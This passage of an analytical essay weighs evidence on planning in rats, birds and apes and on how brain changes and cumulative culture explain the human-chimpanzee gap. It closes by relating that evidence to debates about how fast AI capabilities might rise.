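Suppose that the way to a waterhole involves ten choices between left and right, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 routes, and that only one is safe. Each attempt on any other route carries a 1% risk of death, and an animal that survives learns only that this route was wrong. If it tries the routes in random order without repeating any, it needs about 512 attempts on average. Half of all animals that keep going will be dead after 69 wrong attempts, and the proportion that live to find the safe route is

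(1 − 0.99^1024) / (1,024 × 0.01) ≈ 9.8%.

An animal with a perfect model can run all 1,024 routes in its head and then make one real trip, with no risk.

This leaves out how the animal got the model. If every choice leads to a different place, the routes consist of 2,046 separate stretches of ground, and an animal that must walk each of them to learn about it has gained nothing. The model is useful if the animal can learn the ground safely, for instance by looking at it from a hill. It is also useful if a few facts cover many routes. When all the routes cross the same ten streams, and each stream has two fords, 20 facts about fords are enough. (An animal that could tell which ford had failed would need far fewer real attempts too.)

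Real models make mistakes, which compound over successive steps. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, it predicts ten steps in a row correctly with probability q^10.

| Accuracy per step | Three steps all correct | Ten steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |

A long search also finds routes that look good only because of errors in the model. A model that passes 1% of the 1,023 bad routes as safe will let through about ten. If it is also 95% accurate per step, it will recognise the safe route only 60% of the time. Even so, an animal that tries the routes that passed, and then the rest if it has to, survives to find the safe one about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for an animal with no model. An animal with a model can do better still by looking around and planning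 again after every step, so that it never relies on a prediction ten steps long.

### What rats learn without a reward

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists who studied learning thought that rewards strengthened connections between stimuli and responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a later review, their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought instead that rats learned a map.

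Tolman and Charles Honzik tested three groups of hungry rats in a maze in 1930. As *Tell me why* recounts, one group found food at the end from the first day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved little. The third found none for ten days, but after food appeared on the eleventh, the group caught up with the first and became slightly faster. These rats had been learning the maze without a reward to strengthen the right turns, which psychologists call latent learning.

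Latent learning requires some knowledge of the maze, but a rat may not have to simulate anything to use it. Menezes and colleagues reproduced the effect with a method that stores, for each place and action, how often the learner can expect to visit every other place afterwards. If M(s, s′, a) is that expected number of visits to s′, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there, the value of the action is

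Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′),

where the sum covers all places s′. When food appears in a far corner, every action that usually leads there gains value at once, and the learner never has to trace the steps in between. Simulated learners that first had 50 runs without a reward found the food faster than beginners did.

The method also accounts for Karn and Munn's finding that rats benefited more from exploration that ended at the future site of the food than from wandering for the same length of time. In the simulations, this happens because M depends on how the learner moved while exploring. Such a learner adjusts quickly when the food moves but slowly when a passage closes, which places it between model-free and model-based learners.

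Tolman's best-known evidence for maps was a test of shortcuts, and it has replicated poorly. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding route, then blocked the route and offered 18 straight paths that fanned out from the same starting platform. They excluded six of the paths from their analysis, and 19 of 53 rats (36%) chose the path that led almost directly to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies that used the maze. The animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. The most common result, in 32%, was a preference for paths next to the original route.

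The original experiment had a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have headed for the light, although later studies seldom found that rats did so. The failures are weak evidence that rats have no map, because people, who can certainly work out shortcuts, also mostly followed a visual cue in virtual versions of the test. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze on its own is a poor test of map use.

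### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

Brain recordings give more direct evidence. The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can estimate a rat's location by recording many of these cells at once, and sometimes the estimate moves away from where the rat actually is.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded neurons in rats as they made decisions in a maze with T-shaped junctions. The position estimated from this activity swept ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity could alternate between two upcoming paths, one per cycle, at eight cycles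 a second. At that rate, going through the 1,024 routes in the example would take about two minutes, although a single sweep covers only a short stretch of maze, not ten junctions.

*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sweeps point towards a rat's goal or just reflect where it is facing or moving. In the experiment, a rat waits on one platform of a maze for about ten seconds, often turning around, until two neighbouring platforms rise and it has to choose between them. In 137,651 sweeps from five rats, the sweeps tended to run towards the remembered goal, even when the rat was moving away from it. In the last five seconds before a choice, they pointed to the goal more consistently if the rat went on to choose correctly.

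Yu and colleagues interpret this as planning. However, the direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat moved next, and during the wait the rat did not yet know which platforms would rise. The sweeps in this maze resemble a signal of the goal's direction more than a comparison of two options, and a rat with a good sense of that direction would also choose better.

Place-cell activity before a journey looks more like a plan. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in an arena two metres wide with 36 wells. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a home well that changed daily. While a rat stood still, its place cells sometimes fired in sequences that traced paths 40 centimetres to two metres long in about a tenth of a second. A rat running at half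 a metre per second would take about 20 times as long to cover the same distance.

When the rat was away from home, these sequences tended to end at the home well, and they matched the path it took next better than the path it had just taken. This was also true of the first 19 trips each day, when the rat had never before travelled home from that well, so the sequences were not simply recordings of earlier trips. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* similarly reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ depending on where it is about to go.

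Other experiments have given conflicting results about what the sequences do. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes a study by Singer and colleagues in which sequences just before a choice were more likely to trace the correct path than the wrong one. But *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites an experiment in which the sequences traced places that had held a reward before or that the rat had not visited recently, and were unrelated to its next choice. It suggests that the sequences train a model for later use, much as Dyna practises between real steps. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* supports the related idea that they revise the map itself. After sequences passed a recently locked door, some cells began to fire when the animal was at that spot.

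These explanations are compatible, and an animal that trains on imagined journeys has an internal model whether or not it consults the model before each turn. There is strong evidence that rats represent journeys they are not making, but the evidence that they compare several and choose the best is weaker because most of it is correlational. Researchers have impaired some kinds of memory by interrupting the sequences with electrical stimulation, but this does not show that the rats were comparing routes. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports such sequences outside rodents, in six fruit bats whose brains replayed earlier flights while they rested.

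### Apes, ravens and crows

Most planning experiments with apes and birds test whether an animal will take a tool now for use later. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the two best-known studies. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tool, then let them choose between that tool and three useless objects while the reward was out of reach. The apes had to leave the room, and returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one test. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens a similar choice, in which the useful object was either a stone that operated a box or a bottle cap they could exchange for food. The delays were 15 minutes and 17 hours. Both studies reported that the animals chose the useful object more often than chance.

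Lind thinks that neither result requires planning. All the animals had already earned food with the right object, and the ravens had also learned that the other objects brought nothing. An object that regularly leads to food becomes rewarding in itself, as a click does for a pet trained with a clicker, so the animal may take the tool because it likes it. Hours later, the sight of the apparatus prompts the animal to do what it learned in training. Lind simulated both experiments with a learner that stores only the values of objects and actions, and it reproduced the main patterns.

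He also argues that people underrate this kind of learning, citing programs that have used it to beat humans at chess and Go. Their success is weaker evidence than it seems, because besides learning values from experience, they search through future moves using the rules of the game, which amount to a perfect model.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a test that crows could not pass just by preferring one tool. The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. In each trial, a crow saw, for a minute, one apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose one of five objects: the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus.

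The researchers taught this sequence with the tube, so the stick earned the most food. They then switched to the other two devices, for which the stick was useless. A stone that was right in one trial was wrong in the next. Guessing would give two correct choices out of ten. One crow made nine correct choices, two made seven each and one made three.

Only four of the nine crows that started training reached the test, so the result is weak evidence of how common the ability is. It also does not fully exclude association. A crow might see the dispenser, think of the hook, and still be thinking of it five minutes later, without any expectation about the next quarter of an hour. To test for this, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird. A crow that anticipates the future should then take the apple instead. Even so, the test is not easy. In an earlier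 study, children under five did no better than chance at choosing between two attractive objects when only one would solve a problem they had seen.

Jays provide evidence that doesn't involve tools. Each morning, Caroline Raby and colleagues gave scrub-jays access to one of two compartments, only one of which provided breakfast. When the birds unexpectedly got the chance to store food in the evening, they put more in the compartment without breakfast. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* tested whether jays do this by planning or by following a simpler rule, storing more of a food wherever it has been scarce. The Eurasian jays in its experiments spread their food roughly evenly, which fits neither explanation.

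### Where planning helps

Planning takes time, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each added step. Planning therefore helps an animal only when it has time to think before it acts and when thinking can change the outcome. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) argues that vertebrates seldom met both conditions until they left the water. An animal can see about 100 times farther in air than in water, so a fish may have a second to react to a predator when a land animal would have well over a minute.

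In one simulation, a prey animal had to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. Prey that relied on habit picked a route that had worked before and followed it to the end. Prey that planned could simulate up to 5,000 future states before each move. With four directions to choose from, 5,000 states cover only about six moves ahead, and safety was at least 14 moves away.

In open surroundings like midwater, prey that saw farther survived more often, but habit did as well as planning. The successful routes were nearly all alike and followed the edges. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked the view. Planning was clearly better with intermediate clutter, where the prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from the route to safety. With few obstacles or very many, habit again did about as well. When they shortened the prey's sight in intermediate clutter, the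 advantage of planning disappeared.

Savanna typically has patches of cover between open spaces. Mugan and MacIver used a measure of how gaps are distributed in a landscape to match their simulated worlds to real habitats. Planning had a significant advantage in worlds that resembled land habitats, but not in those that resembled coastal seabeds or coral reefs. They suggest that the move to land, about 380 million years ago, made planning useful enough to evolve.

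The simulated comparison favours planning in two ways. First, the planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, so its predictions suffered much less from compounding errors than a real animal's would. Second, the habit-driven prey kept to its route whatever the predator did, whereas a model-free learner can store different actions for different positions of the predator and so would turn away from danger without planning. Mugan and MacIver chose rigid habits to isolate the effect of ignoring new information, but some of the advantage they found may come from responding to the predator's current position rather than from planning.

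The result for a mixed strategy is probably more robust. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing a well-connected area, and otherwise followed habit, survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. Rats' hippocampal sweeps and hesitations also tend to occur at such places. An animal could therefore get most of the benefit from occasional planning, so planning could more easily evolve gradually.

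Planning probably required more than a move to land. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also needed the larger brains and faster nerve activity of warm-blooded animals. They think mammals probably first planned routes to things that stay put, such as an insect nest they could smell, and later used the same ability against moving predators.

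### The boundary between humans and animals

In the passage that began this series of comparisons, Vinge treats the ability to run "what-if's" as the difference between humans and other animals. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he drew a similar line when he was young, between natural selection, which plays everything out in reality, and intelligence, which reasons by simulation. He came to regard this division as a sign of limited vision, because two examples look like opposites to someone who hasn't seen a third.

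Rats and crows belong between his two examples. If rats, bats and humans inherited their hippocampal sequences from a common ancestor, the ability to represent journeys without making them is roughly 90 million years old. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and Boeckle and colleagues think planning evolved separately in the two lines. Even on the most sceptical reading, in which rats only practise on imagined journeys and crows only remember which tool goes with which device, both animals use more than a list of rewarded actions.

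Vinge could reply that the human version is different enough to count as a new step. Pfeiffer and Foster mention sequences in rats that trace paths up to ten metres long, and *Exploring replay* cites evidence that some sequences run through places the animal has not explored. People can simulate bridges that nobody has built, which is a large difference in what the model contains and how far ahead it reaches. But this makes the transition a long series of extensions, whose possible stages include replay, better habits, short sweeps at junctions and new routes between familiar places.

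Mammals have probably been able to try out journeys in their heads for tens of millions of years without inventing much, which also weakens Vinge's explanation of human speed. Simulation makes each trial quicker and safer, but it doesn't help retain the results.

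## Human brains and knowledge that accumulates

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, after about 99% of the history of nervous systems. Both lineages started with the same brain and had the same time to improve it. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans build machines with thousands of interdependent parts and can design a new one in a few years. Most of the argument for a further jump in intelligence depends on this gap. If a small biological change made such a large difference to what a species can do, a small change to some other kind of mind might do the same. The strength of this argument depends largely on what the change was. The main candidates are better reasoning in individual brains and a better way of keeping what people learn.

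### A forecast about hominins

In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the time of the early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). Neither has ever met an intelligent being. Believer predicts that brains with language will build on one another's work and design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic assumes Believer means that brains will be perhaps 50% faster than natural selection, in which case they would need another eight billion years to catch up, longer than the Sun will last.

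Skeptic's objections are sensible. Brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and a hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell. Skeptic also asks why chimpanzees should fall behind, since they share 95% of the hominins' genome and ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer can only guess. Learning might compound during childhood, slightly better abstraction might allow much longer leaps between designs, or one missing component might make a difference as large as that between walking and flying. Even Believer's boldest forecast, that a billion years from now brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years, greatly underestimates what brains went on to do.

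When a reader objected that this was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wanted to counter the habit of dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd, and the dialogue does that well. But its readers already know that Believer was right. Someone could write an equally persuasive dialogue about octopuses, and its Believer would so far have been wrong.

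Another reader partly answered Skeptic's question about chimpanzees. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire the hominins' improvements, whereas people can copy one another's inventions. This explains why the gap between chimpanzees and hominins kept widening, but not how it began.

### How the brain grew

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees'. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) asked whether this growth came in bursts, when new species appeared, or gradually within each species. They collected the brain volumes of 285 fossil hominins from the past seven million years. The ages, species and family relationships of many fossils are uncertain, and 184 of the 285 had no body-weight estimate of their own. The researchers therefore repeated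 each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

Brains grew relative to body weight within species, and faster in later species. They grew slowly in *Australopithecus africanus*, an early hominin, faster in *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split made no detectable difference. An earlier study, *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, attributed 64% or 88% of the trend to change within lineages, depending on how finely one divides the species, and the rest to the arrival of larger-brained species and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones.

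Püschel and colleagues point out that the acceleration fits theories in which larger brains and culture, language or social life promoted each other. But their data don't cover culture, so other causes would fit too. The Neanderthal evidence suggests that brain growth alone was not enough to produce farming or machines, since Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and developed neither.

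Brain size is also a poor guide to how many neurons a brain contains. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. They estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questions whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the estimate against criticisms of the method and the small sample.

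The comparisons between species matter more than the exact total. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as a human brain has. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, has only about 5.6 billion. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* (2024) gives 16.3 billion for the human cortex, about 8 billion for the chimpanzee's and 1.7 billion for the macaque's.

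Primates pack more neurons into a given volume than most mammals do, and humans follow the primate pattern. Herculano-Houzel's group reports in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons. The share of those neurons in the cortex is also normal for a primate, and not the highest. The total number of neurons is unusual, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans. Neuron counts don't suggest that the human brain is a new kind of organ, though they can't rule out important differences in wiring. By one assessment, in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021), the human brain has changed less from that of early mammals than the brain of the aye-aye, a lemur, has.

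### Genes that only humans have

Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells in the fetus, which can divide into more progenitors or produce neurons. One extra round of doubling before neuron production begins would double the final number of neurons, which is almost exactly the difference between 8 billion and 16.3 billion. A small change in when neuron production begins could therefore have a large effect on size.

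Biologists have found several genes that could affect this timing, most of them incomplete copies of older genes. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (2025) dates one, ARHGAP11B, to about five million years ago. When researchers added it to mouse and marmoset fetuses, their normally smooth brains developed folds. Another group of genes, NOTCH2NL, keeps progenitors dividing. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) describes experiments on organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. When researchers disabled two NOTCH2NL genes in them, progenitors turned into neurons too early. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025) adds evidence that one of the NOTCH2NL genes works with a gene from a different family.

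Nobody knows how much of human brain growth these genes explain. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* points out that the chimpanzee cortex has nearly five times as many neurons as the macaque's, a difference that human-specific genes did not cause. The label "human-specific" may also need revision. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes other apes as having only a single, nonfunctional version of NOTCH2NL, but *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) finds that the family probably multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas. If so, extra copies alone cannot explain human brain growth, although the human copies may work differently.

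### Worden's few percent

Worden drew a similar conclusion about the human brain from his speed limit on natural selection. He estimates that animal brains have evolved for 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If selection adds at most one bit per generation to a species, and a tenth of that goes into the brain, no animal's brain can contain more than about 10 million bits of design. The human brain enlarged rapidly over only the last two million years. Worden allows humans a few bits per generation during that time, only part of which goes into the brain, and concludes that the design found only in human brains is at most a few percent of their total design.

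He does not show the division, and elsewhere he equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, two million years is about 80,000 generations.

| Bits added to the brain per generation | Total over 80,000 generations | Share of 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 240,000 | 2.4% |

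On Worden's own assumptions, then, "a few percent" is generous, but those assumptions are the weak part of the argument. Hledík and colleagues give an example with a ceiling of 600 bits per generation, in a population of about the size Worden gives for early *Homo sapiens*. Over 80,000 generations, that comes to 48 million bits, nearly five times Worden's maximum for a whole brain. Selection probably never worked that fast, but the newer limit does not rule it out.

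The estimate would have another problem even if the speed limit were right. Worden compares two maximums, but the ratio of the true amounts could be larger than the ratio of the maximums. If other primates' brains really contain only one million bits of design, an extra 240,000 would add nearly a quarter.

His conclusion is still plausible even without the speed limit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that when one mutation is useful only in the presence of another, the other has to become common first. A mutation with advantage s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is 875 generations, so only about 90 such steps can happen in a row in 80,000 generations. Many independent changes can spread at the same time, but a complicated new mechanism needs a long sequence. Yudkowsky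 thinks this is why human brains resemble enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection for intelligence became much stronger in the human line.

Worden also uses his figures to argue against a theory of language by Noam Chomsky and colleagues. They propose that "merge", the operation that combines two expressions into a larger one, appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design. In a population of 2^13 people, the chance that somebody in a given generation had it by luck is 2^13 × 2^−24, or about one in 2,000. Worden rejects the theory on this basis, but 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations, so by the same arithmetic the right combination should have turned up about four times. His objection would be much stronger if merge needed 40 bits, because the chance over the whole period would then be about one in 17,000.

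A few percent of new design may also have had very large effects, as the example of one extra doubling shows, so the estimate does not establish what the new design did.

### Better reasoning or better copying

One explanation of the gap is that individual reasoning crossed a threshold. People can think about things that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven, and Yudkowsky says humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence". On this account, writing and science followed because humans had become clever enough to invent them.

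The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson give most of the credit to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve until it exceeds what anyone could discover alone. One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned from them to gather and grind nardoo, a fern. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers seem to have missed the local preparation steps that make it safe. Both men died even though they had plenty of nardoo to eat. A companion, John King, survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

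The dates also support the cultural explanation. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for more than 95% of that time nobody farmed. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, probably without a change in the basic design of the brain. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genes changed up to a hundred times faster after farming began, but he expects that much of this change involved things like digesting milk and wheat.

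Exposure to culture is not enough either. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, correctly carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests in tests published in 1993, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The girl later learned to talk in full sentences, but Kanzi did not. So humans must have inherited something that lets them absorb culture, and researchers disagree largely about whether this is a general ability to reason or a more specific ability to learn from others.

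In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees did much better than the children at one physical task, using a stick to get a reward. On social tasks, which included copying a solution and following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74% and the apes 33% to 36%. These results suggest that social learning is the special human ability, and that later differences in reasoning could result from it.

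Critics replied that the test favoured the children, who were tested by a member of their own species, often with a parent nearby, and had grown up in homes where adults often pointed at things. The results also depend on the children's age. In 2014, Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and others reported that children and apes performed about equally on physical tasks at age two, but that by four the children were ahead on these as well, while the apes had hardly improved. The children may have improved because they spent those two years learning from adults, which would fit Herrmann's explanation, but the result fits a difference in general reasoning equally well if the human brain takes longer to mature.

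In 2012, Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and young children could accumulate knowledge. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin had. Many three- and four-year-olds reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another, and those who received more help got further.

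Chimpanzees have some of this ability. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that in three months, none of 66 chimpanzees had worked out how to get peanuts from a machine. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can evidently learn at least one skill they failed to invent, so the difference between them and humans may be one of degree.

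### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A difference of degree in how accurately skills are copied could have very large effects. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cites work by Hannah Lewis and Laland on copying accuracy. If each expert has one pupil, who learns a skill correctly with probability q, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − q) people before a pupil fails to learn it. That average is 10 people when q is 90%, 20 when q is 95%, and 100 when q is 99%. The longer a skill survives, the more time there is for someone to improve it.

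One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. A species might cross the threshold for catching fish long before it crossed the one for building houses, so the number of skills it could keep might rise smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

Henrich published a model in 2004 that adds the number of learners. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The copies fall short by α on average, but they vary, and β measures how much. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

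Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). That requires 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. A population that falls below the threshold gradually loses the skill, even though its members are as intelligent as before.

The formula also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. For a species of poor copiers, with α at 20 times β, the threshold would be about 270 million learners. No ape has ever been that numerous. A change in the brain that halved this ratio to 10 would lower the threshold to about 12,400. In the model, a modest improvement in individual ability can therefore determine whether culture accumulates, although most of the accumulation then happens outside any one brain.

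Henrich applied his model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's population of about 4,000 had far simpler tools than mainland Australians. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and caught fish, but later ones had stopped. Henrich attributes this loss to the small number of learners. Other researchers think Tasmanians chose to stop fishing because better food was available.

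Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Boyd studied ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But Mark Collard and colleagues had found in 2005 that among 20 hunter-gatherer groups, the risk of food shortages predicted how complex their tools were, and population size did not. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and two others argued that population size does not explain past changes in technology. Henrich and others answered that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, which often includes people in neighbouring groups. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can seldom estimate the size of that population.

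The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. People in groups of 2 to 16 played a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving the net. This supports Henrich's mechanism over short periods, but it cannot show that the mechanism shaped the Stone Age.

If humans owe most of their abilities to culture, they may have crossed a threshold that nobody can cross again. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously. He imagines that a thousand people who pass on 1% of their knowledge might outdo a hundred million who pass on none, while a thousand who pass on everything would still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%. Most of the gain would then come from going from nothing to something. But he points out that the printing press seems to have brought greater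 benefits than writing or speech, even though it came much later. He is willing to believe that humans crossed a threshold, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way across.

### Did thinking pay more as brains improved?

Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of hominin brains that better brain designs raised the value of additional brain tissue. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring hardly any more offspring, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going to something else, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

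He also argues that growth by a factor of about four is evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. He adds that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up, as happened with poison, which millions of species use without any one of them dominating.

The inference from energy is sound as a claim about offspring, but the number of offspring doesn't measure problem-solving. If people preferred the cleverest available mate, or competed mainly with one another, someone slightly cleverer than a rival could gain large rewards without solving any new problem. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection would weaken his conclusion to that extent. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests another cause, that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes. A larger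 food supply could support a larger brain even if the value of extra neurons was falling.

Culture further complicates the argument, because a large brain is more useful to a child who can learn other people's discoveries. The benefits of a large brain may therefore have grown because there was more to learn. The point about competitors is also weaker than it looks, since several hominin species lived at the same time until a few tens of thousands of years ago, and Neanderthals were close competitors. The gap between humans and other living animals is so wide partly because every species in between is extinct.

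### Christiano's reply

*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains the jump differently. Being better at science or at building up a culture did not give chimpanzees' ancestors more offspring, so selection had never directly improved those abilities. Simple changes that would greatly improve them could therefore have remained unused for a long time. When hominins began to live in ways that rewarded such abilities, progress was fast.

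Christiano adds that knowledge helps whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. Natural selection, he writes, "really is optimizing something quite different than 'humanity dominates the world.'" Whatever a process optimises directly tends to improve gradually, while the side effects of that process can change abruptly. Developers try to make AI systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly than technological ability did among the apes.

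In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives rough probabilities for which is the most important. He puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. He puts 40% on these skills being of little use to animals whose other abilities are weaker than ours, and 15% on the skills being too complex for such animals to evolve. If either of the last two explanations is right, the jump reflects something about intelligence itself, and could recur even when someone is deliberately trying to improve it. Ngo also doubts that the problem of shared benefits was so hard to overcome, since other kinds of helpful behaviour have evolved, often starting among relatives.

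A model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1996 suggests that the first two reasons may be hard to tell apart. A talent for learning complicated skills from others has drawbacks, and an animal born with it gains nothing if no animal around it has such skills. The talent could therefore fail to spread while it was rare, even if it would be very valuable once it was common. This supports Christiano's claim that selection missed something useful, but it also means that the talent's usefulness jumps, as Ngo's alternative requires.

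In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys by always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano and expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah compared the human case to a physicist who turns to abstract algebra after years of other mathematics and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had been working on physics. The disagreement is mostly about the outcome of a breeding experiment that no one can run.

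Christiano's argument seriously weakens the inference from a sudden jump in technology to a sudden jump under direct optimisation. It has less force against the more modest conclusion that some changes improve many abilities at once, and that a designer might also find one by accident. Whatever traits selection favoured, a few million years of changes to an ape brain produced a species that could later do algebra, metallurgy and navigation, none of which had affected its ancestors' survival.

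### Flight by selection and by design

The speed of human designers is easiest to judge on problems that natural selection has also solved. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find most designs more easily than natural selection does, because they can imagine a whole device and correct it before building anything. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient and turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's fuel. Engineers use wheels widely, but wheels have evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is rarely useful.

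Powered flight has evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Michael Lee and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the dinosaurs ancestral to birds shrank steadily for about 50 million years before birds appeared. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. By those dates, human designers took 104 years, which made them nearly 500,000 times faster than evolution.

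That ratio exaggerates the Wrights' advantage. Feathers and small bodies must have been useful to the birds' ancestors for reasons other than flight, so the 50 million years were not spent only on developing flight. Each animal also had to grow from an egg, find food and reproduce, which the Wrights' aircraft did not have to do. The Wrights started with petrol engines, bicycle chains and several centuries of mechanics, and they knew that flight was possible because they could see birds doing it.

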